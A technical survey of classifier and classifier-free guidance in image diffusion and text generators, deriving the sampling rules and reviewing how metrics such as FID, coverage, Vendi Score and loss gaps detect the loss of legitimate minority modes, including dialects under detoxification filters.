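# Diversity Loss under Classifier-Guided Generation in Image and Text Models

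## How a classifier steers an image or text generator

A generative model is a program trained to produce new images or texts that resemble its training data. Guidance is a family of methods for steering such a model towards outputs that fit a chosen condition, such as a class of object, a written prompt, or an attribute like a formal tone. Guidance changes how the model samples but not its learned weights. Classifier guidance steers the generator using a second, separately trained model that estimates the probability of the condition given an output. Researchers who work on text usually call this second model a discriminator. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) instead uses the difference between the generator's own prediction with the condition and its prediction without it.

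Most of these methods have a strength setting, and outputs at high strength tend to be more typical of the condition and less varied. Some of the missing outputs can be ones that fit the condition. For example, if a quarter of real corgi photographs show the dog from behind, a strongly guided generator might draw almost no corgis from that angle. Whether and why that happens depends on how guidance changes each sampling step, and these steps are quite different in image generators and language models.

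### Turning noise into an image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise a little at a time. It rests on a simple procedure that runs the other way: take a real image x₀ and mix in random noise over T steps (often 1,000) until nothing recognisable remains. In the standard formulation, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, also use, the noisy image at step t is

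xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise of unit variance and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At small t the result is almost all picture, and at t = T it is almost all noise.

Training uses this formula directly. The training program picks a random image, a random step and a random draw of noise, mixes them, and adjusts a neural network ε_θ(xₜ, t) so that its output comes close, in squared error, to the noise that went in. To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise x_T and walks back. At each step the network's noise estimate gives the mean μ of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images:

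μ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)]

Here αₜ is the share of the signal's variance that survives step t alone, and ᾱₜ is the product of these shares up to t. The sampler then draws xₜ₋₁ from N(μ, Σ), a Gaussian with mean μ and small variance Σ, and repeats. The designer either fixes Σ in advance or trains the network to predict it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Dhariwal and Nichol mostly use 250 steps.

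The noise estimate also has a second reading, and guidance depends on it. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, ∇ log p(x). For an image it is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, which together give the direction of change that raises the image's log-probability fastest. For the noisy images at step t,

∇ log p(xₜ) = −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The sign is negative because adding noise moved the image away from the region of likely images, so returning there means moving opposite to the noise. Each noise level has its own density and therefore its own score.

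A distribution's score does not depend on its normalizing constant, which makes the rest of the derivation short. If a density is f(x)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes it integrate to one, then its log is log f(x) − log Z, and the gradient of log Z with respect to x is zero. A sampler can therefore follow the score without computing Z, which for images would require integrating over every possible image.

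### Turning a prefix into a text

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It breaks the probability of a whole text into a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

At each position the network outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which yields probabilities. The sampler draws a token, appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer prefix. People often restrict the choice of token with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one.

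A diffusion model revises every pixel at every step, but an autoregressive language model never revises a token it has written. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early mistake therefore stays and affects everything after it. A discriminator also has to guide the text before the sentence is complete, and the text methods below differ largely in how they handle this.

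### Deriving classifier guidance from Bayes' rule

Write y for the wanted class. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images of that class:

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

Take logs and then gradients. The term p(y) does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

An unconditional diffusion model, one trained without labels, supplies the first term, the score of the unconditional distribution. A classifier supplies the second, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the pixels, which is routine to compute. Their sum is the score of the conditional distribution, so a model trained without labels can generate images of a chosen class.

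The classifier has to work on noisy, half-finished images, which an ordinary photo classifier does not. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on images with the same kinds of noise as the diffusion model's training images. The classifier can be small. At a resolution of 256×256, theirs has 54 million parameters, compared with 554 million for the diffusion model it steers.

That is the idea in terms of scores. The sampler, though, takes discrete random steps, and the derivation for one of them shows where an approximation enters. For the step from xₜ₊₁ to the cleaner xₜ, Bayes' rule reads

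p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) = p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) / p(y | xₜ₊₁)

The noising procedure does not depend on labels, so once xₜ is known, the noisier image xₜ₊₁ adds no information about y, and the middle factor reduces to p(y | xₜ). The denominator does not involve xₜ and acts as a constant. This leaves the generator's Gaussian N(μ, Σ) multiplied by the classifier's probability.

Nobody can sample from that product exactly, so Dhariwal and Nichol, following earlier work on diffusion, replace log p(y | xₜ) near μ by a straight line with slope g, the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) at μ. Up to constants, the log of the product becomes

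−½ (xₜ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜ − μ) + (xₜ − μ)ᵀ g

and completing the square turns this into

−½ (xₜ − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜ − μ − Σg)

which is again the log-density of a Gaussian. Its variance is still Σ, and its mean has moved from μ to μ + Σg. The approximation is good when the classifier's log-probability bends little over the width of one step, which is reasonable if there are many small steps.

With an adjustable scale s on the gradient, the complete sampling rule is:

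draw xₜ₋₁ from N(μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | xₜ), Σ)

The published rule evaluates the gradient at the current image rather than at μ, but the two points are close together when the steps are small. Guidance therefore only shifts the mean of each step, by the scale s times the step's variance times the classifier's gradient. Suppose the step has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a single pixel value, so its variance is 0.01, and the classifier's gradient is 3. At s = 1 the mean moves by 0.03, which is well within the step's ordinary randomness. At s = 10 it moves by 0.3, or three standard deviations, and nearly every draw lands on values that the unguided generator would rarely have produced from the same starting point. The larger shift also requires the straight-line approximation to hold farther from μ.

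Some samplers have no randomness to shift. DDIM, a deterministic sampler that people use when they want few steps, is the common case. There Dhariwal and Nichol go back to scores and alter the noise estimate itself:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s √(1 − ᾱₜ) ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Their printed pseudocode for this version lists s as an input but omits it from the formula, so anyone who copies it literally gets s = 1 whatever scale they set.

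### From a gradient scale to an exponent

Multiplying the gradient by s looks like an engineering fix, and it began as one: at s = 1, Dhariwal and Nichol's early samples from an unconditional model did not look like the requested class. But it has an exact meaning. Since s · log p = log pˢ,

s · ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log [p(y | x)^s / Z]

for any constant Z. The scaled push is the push that a different, sharper classifier would give, one whose probabilities are proportional to the original's raised to the power s. The target is no longer p(x) p(y | x) but p(x) p(y | x)^s.

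A large exponent greatly amplifies differences in the classifier's confidence. Suppose two images are equally likely under the generator, and the classifier gives the wanted class a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The target favours the first image by 1.5 to 1 with an exponent of 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, with an exponent of 10. Yet both images may be good members of the class, and the second may score lower only because its pose is harder to classify.

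Papers count this exponent in different ways, which causes a good deal of confusion when people compare settings. It helps to fix one quantity, the total guidance weight γ, as the exponent in

p(x) · p(y | x)^γ

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention. At γ = 0 the condition has no effect, at γ = 1 the formula gives the true conditional distribution, and above 1 it overemphasises the condition. The distribution proportional to this product is called the tilted distribution. Guidance nominally targets this distribution, though real samplers often fail to reproduce it.

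For classifier guidance on an unconditional model, γ is just s. But Dhariwal and Nichol also applied their classifier to diffusion models that already took the class label as an input. Such a model starts from p(x | y), which is proportional to p(x) p(y | x) and so already contains one power of the classifier term. Adding s more gives

p(x | y) · p(y | x)^s ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^(1+s)

and therefore γ = 1 + s. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, spell out this equivalence and then define their own weight w on top of a conditional model, so that γ = 1 + w. Later CFG papers mostly write the total weight directly, as γ or ω.

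| Setting | Symbol in the papers | Total weight γ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance, unconditional model | s | s | s = 10 means γ = 10 |
| Classifier guidance, conditional model | s | 1 + s | s = 1 means γ = 2 |
| CFG as first published | w | 1 + w | w = 0.3 means γ = 1.3 |
| CFG in most later papers | γ or ω | the same number | ω = 1.5 means γ = 1.5 |

How a paper's weight converts to γ depends on the value at which its formula reduces to the plain conditional prediction. If that value is 0, γ is the paper's weight plus one. If it is 1, the paper's weight is already γ.

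The conversion is exact for true probabilities but only approximate for trained networks, because a conditional generator and a separately trained classifier may imply different values of p(y | x). Ho and Salimans note that Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a conditional model, although in theory an unconditional model with a larger weight should have done as well.

### Guidance by an implicit classifier

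Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. Ho and Salimans use one network that can make its noise estimate with the condition, ε(xₜ, y), or without it, ε(xₜ). At each step they combine the two:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, y) − w · ε(xₜ)

Rearranged in terms of the total weight, this is

ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + γ · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ)]

The sampler starts at the unconditional estimate and moves toward the conditional estimate by γ times the distance between them. At γ = 1 the result is the conditional estimate, and at higher values it lies beyond it. Each step requires two runs of the network.

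The connection to classifiers comes from turning Bayes' rule around. A pair of generators, one conditional and one not, already implies a classifier:

p(y | xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | y) / p(xₜ)

Its gradient is the difference of two scores, ∇ log p(xₜ | y) − ∇ log p(xₜ). If both noise estimates are exact, the relation between noise and score makes that difference equal to −[ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ)] / √(1 − ᾱₜ). Now put this gradient into the noise-estimate version of classifier guidance, with scale w on the conditional model. The square roots cancel:

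ε(xₜ, y) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ)] = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, y) − w · ε(xₜ)

This is the CFG formula. With exact scores, then, CFG is classifier guidance, and the classifier is the generator's own.

The condition about exact scores matters because a true score is the gradient of some function, as is a true classifier's push, but a neural network's noise estimates need not be. Ho and Salimans stress that the difference between two such estimates is generally not the gradient of any classifier. It is safer to treat the implicit classifier as an explanation of the formula's form than as a part of the network that could be extracted and inspected.

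Sanchez and colleagues carry the same formula over to language models, with the user's prompt as the condition. For each candidate token they compute

log P(token | text so far) + γ · [log P(token | prompt, text so far) − log P(token | text so far)]

and sample from the renormalised result. An ordinary language model can do this without retraining, because it can predict the next token with the prompt in view or with the prompt left out.

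### Discriminators in text generation

Classifier guidance applies less directly to text than to images because tokens, unlike pixel values, are discrete. A word can't be moved slightly in the direction that makes it more formal, so a text method must either apply the gradient to something other than the tokens or work without a gradient.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, apply it to the language model's internal state. Their method, PPLM, uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in its version with 345 million parameters. Such a model stores, for each earlier token and in each layer, two vectors known as a key and a value, and the past affects later predictions only through them. Call the whole store H. Before each new token, PPLM computes a change ΔH that starts at zero and grows by repeated gradient steps:

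ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^k

Here a is the wanted attribute, α is a step size and k controls how much the gradient's length affects the update. (The paper's symbol for k is γ, which is unrelated to the total weight.) The update is usually repeated three to ten times. The model then runs again with H + ΔH in place of H, and the sampler draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

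The attribute model can be very small. In one variant it is a list of topic words, and log p(a | x) is the log of the total probability that the language model assigns to those words as the next token. In the other it is a single-layer classifier on the averaged hidden states, with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Following the attribute gradient alone soon produces improbable nonsense that scores well on the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues limit this in two ways. They add a penalty to the update based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered next-token distribution departs from the original. They also sample each token from a distribution proportional to p̃^r · p^(1−r), where p̃ is the altered probability, p is the original, and r is between 0.8 and 0.95.

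None of these settings corresponds to γ. Setting the strength to zero recovers the original model, but no particular value marks the true conditional distribution. Some PPLM results also include a second selection step, in which the program generates several texts, discards the most repetitive, and keeps the one with the highest attribute score. Readers need to know whether a given result includes this step.

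GeDi does without gradients. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, multiply the next-token probabilities by a classifier's verdict on each candidate. Done naively this is slow, since an ordinary classifier would have to run once for every token in a vocabulary of 20,000 or more. Their way round it is a small class-conditional language model, one that writes in a given class when a control code for that class precedes the text. It runs twice, once with the code c for the wanted class and once with the code c′ for its opposite, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of predictions into class probabilities for every candidate at once:

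P(c | x₁ … xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁ … xₜ | c) / [P(c) P(x₁ … xₜ | c) + P(c′) P(x₁ … xₜ | c′)]

Taking the contrast also removes whatever the two classes share. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code, and in the ratio this preference cancels, leaving mostly the sentiment. The large model's next-token probabilities then become

P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · P(c | x₁ … xₜ)^ω

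after renormalising. This looks like the tilted distribution with γ = ω, and the default of ω = 30 looks enormous. The two numbers are not comparable, however, because Krause and colleagues first raise each likelihood in the class probability to the power α/t, where t is the length of the text so far and α a learned scale. Suppose that after 30 tokens a text is 20 times as likely under c as under c′, with equal priors. Plain Bayes gives a class probability of 0.95. With α = 1, the length-normalised version gives about 0.52. Published settings differ widely as well: Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, set ω to 0.3 when they measured how well the guided model predicted existing text, because at 30 it gave some of that text almost no probability.

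GeDi also filters candidate tokens. It ranks them by class probability and keeps the top ones until they hold at least 20% of the reweighted probability, along with every token whose class probability exceeds 0.8. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which reweighting with a finite exponent cannot do to a token that started with a nonzero probability.

Guidance from a classifier that scores only the text so far can have unintended effects. When Krause and colleagues guided GPT-2 away from toxic language, some outputs were very short and broke off mid-sentence. They suggest that the classifier could not confidently rate a text as harmless until it had ended, so the guidance favoured ending it early. They added a prior in favour of "harmless" to correct this.

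Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, build the future into the classifier. Their discriminator reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The training data need no new labels: every prefix of a labelled text becomes an example and carries the label of the whole. At each position the method takes the generator's 200 most probable next tokens, multiplies each one's probability by the discriminator's estimate for the prefix that would result, and renormalises:

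P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) · P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In one example, the generator must end a ten-syllable line of verse with a word that rhymes with "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A classifier that checked only whether the text so far rhymed would not have favoured "pretty".

Apart from the cut at 200 tokens, this is ordinary conditioning. The omitted normalising constant at position i is 1 / P(a | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), so each discriminator term cancels with the next step's constant when the steps are multiplied. The product is P(X) · P(a | X) / P(a), which is Bayes' rule for the whole text X. Yang and Klein keep the exponent on the discriminator term at 1. They note that scaling the discriminator's output would be trivial, but they decline to do so because the result would no longer follow the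 Bayesian factorisation. With any other exponent the terms no longer cancel, so reweighting token by token does not in general produce the tilted distribution over whole texts.

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of text generator, work more like image generators. They begin with a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine many of them at once. Inception, Google and NVIDIA have all released such models. To guide them, Kuleshov and colleagues add γ times the classifier's log-probability to the generator's own at each refinement step. Their γ is the exponent defined above, and their CFG formula uses it in the same way.

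The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it reweights | When | By what | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | The mean of the next, cleaner image | Every denoising step | Gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images | γ = s, or 1 + s on a conditional model |
| CFG | The noise estimate, or the next-token log-probabilities | Every denoising step or token | Difference between conditional and unconditional predictions | γ = 1 + w |
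| PPLM | Stored keys and values, and through them the next-token probabilities | Every token, in 3 to 10 updates | Gradient of a small classifier or word list | No equivalent of γ |
| GeDi | The next-token probabilities, with some set to zero | Every token | Bayes' rule over two class-conditional predictions for the text so far | ω, with no fixed conversion to γ |
| FUDGE | The probabilities of the 200 likeliest next tokens | Every token | A forecast, from the prefix, of the finished text's attribute | γ = 1 |

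## Defining and measuring the loss of a legitimate mode

A mode is a distinct cluster of similar outputs, such as one pose of an animal or one dialect of English. It is a legitimate minority mode if its members satisfy the condition and make up a small but real share of what a faithful generator would produce. Mode loss is a fall in that share, possibly to zero. In within-mode contraction, the mode keeps its share but its members become more alike. For example, a generator might still draw a quarter of its corgis from behind but put all of those on the same lawn. Most standard measures respond to both effects without distinguishing them.

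### The reference distribution

Whether a mode's share of outputs has fallen depends on the reference distribution. For guidance, the right reference is p(x | y), the true distribution of outputs that satisfy the condition. Nobody can write this distribution down, so in practice researchers approximate it with a held-out sample of real images or texts that have the right label.

The unconditional distribution p(x) is an unsuitable baseline for measuring mode loss, because a condition should change each mode's share of the samples. For example, slang should become rarer when someone asks for a formal letter. A selection of the model's best-looking samples is also unsuitable, because people who choose good examples of a class often choose typical ones.

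The conditional model's own output at γ = 1 is a useful second baseline, but it can't replace real data, because a generator may lack variety for reasons unrelated to guidance. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared pretrained image generators with held-out real images on several datasets and found the real images more diverse every time. They suspect this is because the model learns only from a finite sample, which contains less variety than the population it came from. A mode missing at γ = 5 may therefore have already been missing at γ = 1. Comparing real data with output at γ = 1 shows what the model lost before the guidance was strengthened, and any further loss at higher weights comes from the stronger guidance.

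For some conditions the reference also depends on who does the labelling. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three people rate each machine-written text for toxicity. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because raters disagree about some texts, the set of legitimate non-toxic texts has no sharp boundary, and anyone who reports mode loss under such a condition should state whose labels define that set.

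### What guidance may remove

Strong guidance can make four kinds of output rarer, and only some of these changes are losses. As intended, it removes outputs that miss the condition, such as a fox when the request was for a corgi. It also removes the model's own artefacts, such as a corgi with five legs. These outputs have no share in the reference distribution, so removing them loses nothing legitimate.

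Guidance also removes atypical outputs that satisfy the condition. The classifier's lower confidence in them may be justified, since an image of a corgi from behind could also show another breed. Finally, guidance removes outputs that the classifier misjudges. Welbl and colleagues give an example from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the texts that their unmodified language model generated from a set of web prompts, but in 4.1% of those that the classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity. When one of the researchers read 50 such texts, 34% seemed toxic, 32% seemed to be the classifier's mistakes and the rest were unclear.

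All four changes reduce the overall variety of the outputs, so a drop in a diversity score does not prove harm. Average quality can also rise when guidance removes good outputs along with bad ones.

### Two subgroups under the ideal tilt

A small calculation shows how much loss to expect from the tilted distribution itself. Suppose the images that satisfy a condition fall into two subgroups, with A holding 80% of p(x | y) and B holding 20%. A correct classifier gives every image in A a probability of 0.95 and every image in B 0.60, because 40% of the pictures that look like B really show something else. By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(y | x)^γ is proportional to p(x | y) p(y | x)^(γ−1), so the odds of B against A in the tilted distribution are

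(0.20 / 0.80) · (0.60 / 0.95)^(γ−1)

Each extra unit of γ multiplies B's odds by 0.63. The table compares this case with two variants. In the first, the classifier is equally confident about both subgroups. In the second, the classifier guides an unconditional model and wrongly assigns B a probability of 0.60, although the true probabilities for the two subgroups are equal.

| Total weight γ | B's share, 0.60 is correct | B's share, equal confidence | B's share, 0.60 is an error |
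|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.25% | 20% | 0.16% |

If the classifier is equally confident in both modes, B keeps its 20% share at every weight, even though it is the minority. If the confidences were reversed, with 0.95 for B and 0.60 for A, B would grow to 61% of the outputs at γ = 5. The ideal tilt therefore penalises low classifier confidence, not rarity, and rare modes lose share only to the extent that classifiers assign them lower confidence.

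The classifier's error adds to the loss even at γ = 1, the setting that should reproduce the true conditional distribution. B has already lost a third of its share there. A conditional generator avoids this at γ = 1 because the classifier's scale s is zero, but the same error enters as soon as s rises.

The example also shows why p(x) is a poor reference. When 0.60 is correct, B makes up 28% of the two subgroups combined in the unconditional distribution. Someone who used that share as the reference would report a loss at γ = 1, even though the condition has only removed pictures that show something else.

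### Scores that compare whole distributions

Nearly every image measure first passes the real and generated images through a pretrained network and compares the resulting feature vectors, because shifting a picture by a single pixel can greatly change distances between raw pixels. The choice of network can strongly affect the score. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored a generator of spoken digits using images of the sound. With a network trained on photographs, the generated set appeared to cover 2% of the real recordings. With a randomly initialised network, it appeared to cover 65%, which better matched what they heard. A score also cannot reveal the loss of a mode if the network's features do not separate that mode from its neighbours.

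The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the most widely used image score. It summarises each set of feature vectors by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians with those parameters:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

FID, for which lower is better, uses real data as its reference, but it combines realism and variety into one number, and losing a small mode barely changes it. Suppose 2% of the real images lie three standard deviations away from the rest along one feature, and a generator matches everything else but drops that 2%. The resulting FID is the same as if the generator had matched all the real images but shifted each one by a tenth of a standard deviation along that feature. Guidance can therefore remove a minority mode and still improve FID, if it also removes artefacts that had shifted the feature averages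 away from those of the real images.

The Inception Score uses no real images at all. A classifier assigns each generated image probabilities over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the score is

exp( average over images of KL( P(class | image) ‖ P(class) ) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and P(class) is the average over all the generated images. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set as a whole spans many classes. A generator that produced one perfect picture per class, over and over, would come close to the maximum of 1,000. The Inception Score can reveal that whole classes are missing, but variety within a class does not enter into it.

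### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall separate realism from variety. Precision is the share of generated images that lie near real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie near generated ones. The usual version defines "near" with balls. Each ball is centred on one image and reaches as far as that image's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements. Density counts how many real images' balls contain each generated image, and coverage moves the balls for recall from the generated images to the real ones:

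recall = share of real images that lie inside the ball of at least one generated image

coverage = share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image

Precision and density measure realism and can remain perfect after a mode has vanished. Recall and coverage are the relevant metrics for mode loss, but recall has serious weaknesses. Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, for which both metrics should be 1, and got a recall of 0.67 and a coverage of 0.97. They then built a mixture of ten modes and gradually moved samples from nine of them into the tenth. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not reflect the change until about 90% of the samples were in a single mode. Recall also rises when a generator produces strange images, because it counts the real images that fall inside nearest-neighbour balls around the generated ones,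 and an isolated image has a large ball that contains many real images. Adding outliers to a set of generated bedroom images raised recall by more than 15% and coverage by less than 2%.

Coverage has a weakness of its own, in that one generated image in a ball counts as much as fifty. For two identical distributions and large samples, Naeem and colleagues derive an expected coverage of 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 at their recommended k = 5. The same counting argument extends to a mode whose share has changed. If the generated share is f times the real share, the chance that a real image in that mode counts as covered is about

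1 − 1/(1 + f)^k

A mode that has lost half its outputs (f = 0.5) is still 87% covered. In the two-subgroup example, subgroup B has lost four fifths of its share at γ = 5, but 58% of its images still count as covered.

Two recent metrics address this by taking the number of generated images into account. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives each real image partial credit for every generated image in its ball, up to full credit at k images. It then calibrates the average so that a score of 0.8 means the generated set is as good as a mix of 80% real samples and 20% bad ones. *CADMA* (2026) pairs real images with generated ones inside their balls, using each image at most once. Its score is the largest share of real images that can be paired at the same time, so a single generated image can no longer cover many real ones.

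The next table gives ordinary coverage and this matched coverage for the two subgroups when the classifier is correct. It assumes large samples and a generator that reproduces the tilted distribution exactly.

| γ | B's share of outputs | Coverage, k = 5 | Matched coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.901 | 0.838 |
| 11 | 0.25% | 0.798 | 0.803 |

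At γ = 2, B has lost a third of its share, but ordinary coverage has fallen by less than half a percentage point. *CADMA* reports the difference between ordinary and matched coverage as a "mode dropping" score. The score rises as a mode thins out, then falls as the mode disappears and the two coverage values converge again. A low score can therefore mean either no loss or total loss, so it has to be read alongside matched coverage.

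*CADMA* compared the metrics in controlled tests on artificial data and small photographs, where the correct value was known at every stage. The average error was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage (Salvy and colleagues' metric) and 0.027 for matched coverage. Most of the tests concentrated samples in one mode or replaced them with outliers, which is what the new metrics were built to detect, but the difference in error is large enough to matter.

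Average coverage can rise under guidance even if every rare mode remains absent. When Salvy and colleagues scored DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, guidance raised its Clipped Coverage. The increase came from real images that were already partly covered and became fully covered, while the uncovered ones stayed uncovered. The distribution of scores over individual real images is therefore more informative than their mean.

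The loss of a very small mode is also hard to detect. Salvy and colleagues added up to 25 photographs of trucks to a real set of 20,000 other images and left the generated set without any. Clipped Coverage fell as they added trucks. But 25 images are about 0.1% of the set, so the drop should be of that order, and the score also varies between random samples. They report only that its standard deviation is below 0.01 for 50,000 images. Their comparison worked because the generated set stayed the same throughout, but a change that small between two separate runs could easily be noise.

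Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) make the broadest criticism of this family in *Position*, which runs six diversity metrics on simple artificial tests with known answers. All six failed when the real data had two modes and the generator produced one broad blob across both. All six also failed when the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and agreed in many others, because the agreement outweighed the difference in the overall distance. A minority mode that differs from the majority in a single attribute, such as the direction an animal faces, is in the same situation. Clipped Coverage, a later metric, passes the first of these tests according to Salvy and colleagues, but it also fails the one-dimension test.

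Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics they tested can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that dataset size affects them all. They recommend a probabilistic version of recall for detecting lost modes, but its average error in the *CADMA* tests was 0.174. It seems safest to use these scores only to compare settings of one model on equal sample sizes, and to use other evidence to judge whether a particular mode has been lost.

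### Diversity without a reference

The Vendi Score needs only the generated set. It starts from a matrix K of similarities between all pairs of n outputs, where each output has similarity 1 with itself. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

The score is roughly a count of distinct kinds of output. If the outputs fall into m equally common groups, identical within each group and wholly dissimilar across groups, the score is m. With two groups, the score is 2 if each has a 50% share and 1.65 if the shares are 80% and 20%, regardless of which group is larger. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that the outputs are closer to the reference, and the score can stay the same even if the majority and minority groups swap shares.

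The score also depends on sample size, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. In their measurements on real photographs, it was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which the exact calculation is practical.

People judge diversity unreliably unless someone tells them what to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two image sets was more diverse. With eight images in each set and no attribute named, annotators answered correctly 27% of the time. Naming the attribute, such as the material of a cup, raised this to 53%, and asking annotators to first count the different materials in each set raised it to 78%. The Vendi Score matched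 human judgements collected with the counting question about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the two models being compared differed more, so it is useful mainly for finding large differences.

### Measures for text

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs repeat each other. BLEU scores the overlap in short word sequences between a text and reference texts, and self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a higher value means less variety. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to a model that paraphrases questions, with five outputs per question. Forcing the model to commit to actual words at every refinement step brought the paraphrases closer to the reference paraphrases, raising BLEU from 30.8 to 34.2, but also made them much more alike, raising self-BLEU from 59.5 to 81.8. Self-BLEU does not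 show which phrasings went missing, or whether people use them. Five outputs are also too few to study a rare mode, since a model that correctly produces a mode 2% of the time will still miss it in five samples about 90% of the time.

Token entropy is −Σ p ln p over the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over positions. It falls when guidance makes next-token predictions more certain, but it hardly responds to choices that occur only once in a text. A choice between two dialects with probabilities of 80% and 20% contributes 0.50 nats of entropy (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Over a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.005 nats per token, so the minority dialect could disappear without visibly changing the average.

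MAUVE uses real text as a reference. It converts real and generated texts into feature vectors with a language model, clusters them together, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. Because it compares frequencies, MAUVE can in principle respond to a mode becoming rarer. But its single score doesn't separate missing modes from unrealistic text, and it depends on how the texts are clustered. If the clusters follow topic and both dialects cover the same topics, losing one dialect may change the score little.

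### Why loss on a group's text can stay low

A more targeted approach is to measure how well the guided model predicts real text by or about a group. The usual measure is loss per token, −(1/n) ln p(x) for a text x of n tokens, whose exponential is called perplexity. The loss gap is the guided model's loss per token minus the unguided model's. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both used measures of this kind to compare dialects. A large gap is good evidence of damage, but Welbl and colleagues prove that a small gap is no evidence of safety.

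Their argument concerns a filter at generation time. The model writes a whole text x, and the filter accepts it with probability c(x), which is never below some minimum ε. After a rejection the model writes a new text. The filtered system then produces x with probability

p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, this is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by n shows that the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

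−ln(ε) / n

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the change in loss is 0.046 nats, which is under 2% of the unfiltered model's loss of 2.40 nats per token on ordinary web text.

Suppose a group accounts for 20% of the model's texts, and the filter accepts those texts only 1% of the time and all others always. The group's share drops to 0.25%, but the loss on its texts rises by only 0.044 nats per token. In general, if a group's share falls from q to q′ and its texts are otherwise unaffected, the loss per token on them rises by ln(q/q′)/n, where n is the number of tokens in each text. The increase is small because the drop in share adds to the loss only once per text, and that addition is averaged over n tokens. The loss calculation also gives the model each real prefix, so after a few words in a dialect the model still predicts more of the dialect well, even though it has become much less likely to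 start a text in it.

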